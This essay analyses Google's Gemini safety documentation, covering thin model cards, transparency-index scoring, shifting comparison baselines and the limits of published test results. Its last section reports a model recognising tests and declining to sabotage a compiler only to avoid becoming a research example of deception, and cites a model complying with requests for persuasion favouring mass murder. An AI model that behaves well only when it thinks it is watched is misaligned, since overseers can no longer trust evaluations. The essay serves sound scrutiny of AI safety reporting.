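Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) and pointed out that it lacked red-teaming results. He suggested that Google either hadn't finished its testing or was holding back the results until the model left preview. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

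That report came out on 17 June, about 12 weeks after the launch. It gave violation rates from automated red teaming and success rates for prompt injection, which filled part of the gap Bankston had noticed. It still gave no rates from human red teams or outside testers.

The June report also suggests that some testing came after the launch. The outside groups tested a version called Preview 05-06, which, if the name is a date, appeared about six weeks after the first public version. This doesn't contradict the spokesperson, who had mentioned only internal tests.

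Whether Google broke a promise depends partly on whether a preview counts as a release. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote also set no deadline for the reports. But Google was already offering the preview widely to American college students, so calling it a preview is a fairly weak excuse for the delay. For three weeks, those students had only Google's word that it had done the testing. The delay is not evidence that the tests went badly.

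Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish its fuller report once per model family. He feared that specialised versions would get no safety results of their own, even though fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that August, so his fear came true at most in part.

### Two points out of nine

Stanford CRFM graded Google's disclosures about Gemini 2.5 Pro for its 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Google answered a long list of questions, and the graders gave each answer one point or none. Nine questions concern safety tests and mitigations (measures that reduce risk, such as safety training).

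| What the index asks for | Points | Graders' reason |
|---|---|---|
| The risks considered | 1 | Google lists them |
| Test results for most of those risks, at release | 0 | Most risks have no precise figures |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 0 | Google doesn't publish them |
| The outside groups that tested the model before release | 0 | Google doesn't name them |
| The number and type of contracted testers | 0 | Google gives no statistics |
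| The mitigations applied after pre-training | 1 | Google names SFT and RL\*F |
| Which mitigation addresses which risk | 0 | Google doesn't match them up |
| Results with and without the mitigations | 0 | Google compares model versions instead |
| Code and prompts for repeating that comparison | 0 | Google doesn't publish them |

Google came close to a third point. Its answer lists ten risks, of which six are kinds of harmful content and four come from the Frontier Safety Framework. The graders accepted the results for the four framework risks but found nothing precise enough on the six kinds of content. The technical report does give a violation rate for dangerous content under automated red teaming. Counting that rate would bring the total to five, one short of the majority the index requires. One more figure, such as a violation rate for hate speech, might have been enough.

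The question about results with and without mitigations matters most for judging safety training. Stanford CRFM gave developers a hypothetical example of an answer that would earn the point, in which attacks on cybersecurity topics succeed 56% of the time before the mitigations and 10% afterwards. Google instead cited its comparisons between successive models, which can't isolate the effect of the mitigations.

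Google says it withholds what others would need to repeat its mitigation tests for safety and security reasons. That is reasonable for the prompts but much less convincing for the testers' names, which wouldn't help anyone jailbreak Gemini. The testers may have wanted to stay anonymous, but Google didn't give that as a reason. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was naming some of the outside groups that tested Gemini 3, as the graders had asked. The index also covers payment and who controls publication of the results.

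### Points for doing nothing

The index measures openness, so a developer can earn points without taking safety measures. It earns the point for outside testing before release by stating that no outsider tested the model, and the point for contracted testers by stating that it hired none. It can earn all four points on mitigations by reporting that it doesn't mitigate risk.

A developer with no outside testers and no safety training could therefore score six of the nine points by admitting it, while Google scored two. It makes sense for the index to reward this, because the admission would warn anyone deciding whether to use the model, but six points would not be evidence that the model refuses jailbreaks.

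Full marks wouldn't show that safety training generalizes, either. The made-up answer uses HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests that Mitra used on Gemma. A developer could train on those requests, then report an excellent score and earn the point.

A separate question in the index asks how much the test data overlaps with the training data, but only for tests of what the model can do. Google replied that it holds out the prompts for its safety tests, but the graders gave no point because it didn't state the amount of overlap. A similar question about safety would be useful if it covered attack methods as well as prompts. A developer might then have to disclose, for example, that 18 of the 20 jailbreak methods in its test also appeared in its safety training.

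### Changes without a starting point

The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, is a similar catalogue for AI agents. Its 2025 *Gemini* entry covers the Gemini app and summarises the Gemini 2.5 Pro card's policy tests as "absolute numbers not reported", with violations generally lower than for the previous generation. On outside testing, the compilers found that Google mentioned external red-teamers but didn't name them.

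The first finding is correct for the card's policy tests, but it doesn't apply to everything Google published on Gemini 2.5, because the June report includes some absolute rates. Readers who see only the index entry could easily miss this difference.

The latest Flash cards still refer readers to other documents. For more on the limitations of Gemini 3.8 Flash, its card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers them to the 3.6 Flash card.

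The February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was also short on detail, and thezvi called it "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

### The Argon documents

Google handled the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon better than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose users waited three weeks for six pages of documentation. The Indian Express reported that only a group of trusted cyber defenders could use Argon at first. On the day of the broad release, Google DeepMind updated the model card and published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents the company's approach to safety. Most users therefore probably had both documents from the start.

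thezvi greeted the 217-page safety report with "This is The Way". He also found it frustrating, because it often concentrated on the wrong details and gave scores that he had no way to interpret. A report can be 36 times as long as the old card and still leave out the one line that explains what a score means.

He is also wary of "holistic" assessments, in which a developer runs many tests and forms an overall judgement from them. He argues that these work if the developer has a strong safety culture, but fail completely if the people in charge only want to look safe. Outsiders can check whether a score passed a limit the developer set beforehand, but they can't check an overall judgement in the same way, even with every score that went into it.

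### A choice of two baselines

The most specific charge from thezvi is that Google compares Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which one Argon beats. He says the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

His summary includes both baselines, 3.1 Pro for forbidden content, such as child sexual abuse material, and 3.8 Flash for prompt injection.

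Because of its release schedule, Google had two plausible baselines for Argon, 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash, and either is fine if Google uses it consistently. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google kept releasing Flash models over the summer but no new flagship. By October, the previous Pro model was almost eight months old and the newest Flash model about six weeks old. Comparing Argon with 3.1 Pro shows how Google's largest models have changed, while comparing it with 3.8 Flash shows whether Argon improves on the latest release.

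Switching the model used for comparison can hide a decline in safety. Suppose 3.1 Pro breaks policy on 15% of prompts in some test, 3.8 Flash on 8% and Argon on 12%. If Google reports only the comparison with 3.1 Pro, Argon looks 3 points better, but a customer moving from 3.8 Flash would get a model that is 4 points worse.

The freedom to choose also makes lucky wins more common. If the three models were equally safe and only chance separated their scores, Argon would beat any one baseline half the time, but it would beat at least one of the two in two tests out of three. The chance of winning ten independent tests in a row would rise from about 0.1% to

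(2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

That is 18 times as high but still small, so luck and a flexible baseline are unlikely to produce a long run of wins on their own. If thezvi is right, Argon more likely improved on most tests, and switching baselines hides a few where it didn't.

For prompt injection, 3.8 Flash may be the harder baseline to beat. In the previous generation with published rates, 2.5 Flash resisted two of Google's three attack methods better than 2.5 Pro. If so, using it as the baseline would count in Google's favour.

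The switching doesn't prove intent, either. A report this long has many contributors, and each team may have used whichever older results it had. Google's cards also contain baseline errors that benefit no one, such as a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card that names the wrong older model. Google could easily end the argument by printing all three models' scores side by side for every test.

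The longer report attracts more detailed criticism because it gives critics more to examine. thezvi could notice the changing baselines only because Google had published many comparisons, while a six-page card contains few claims to compare. The number of complaints about a document is therefore a poor guide to how much Google left out of it.

### What reading can't reveal

A reader without access to the model can check whether Google published a success rate, whether it named the baseline, and whether two claims conflict. These checks are useful because no one can test a claim without a number. But the reader has to trust the published numbers, and can't tell how the model would respond to an attack that Google didn't try.

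In the November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google claims that the model outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro on safety. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from FAR.AI, found a problem that the card does not reveal. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to write persuasion in favour of things like mass murder and torture, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it 35% of the time.

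Even a complete and honest report might give too good an impression of a model that can tell when it is being tested. thezvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that the evidence on how much this affects its behaviour is mixed. He quotes an example in which Argon decides against sabotaging a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Google could report that test accurately, and readers still wouldn't know what Argon would do if it believed it wasn't being tested.
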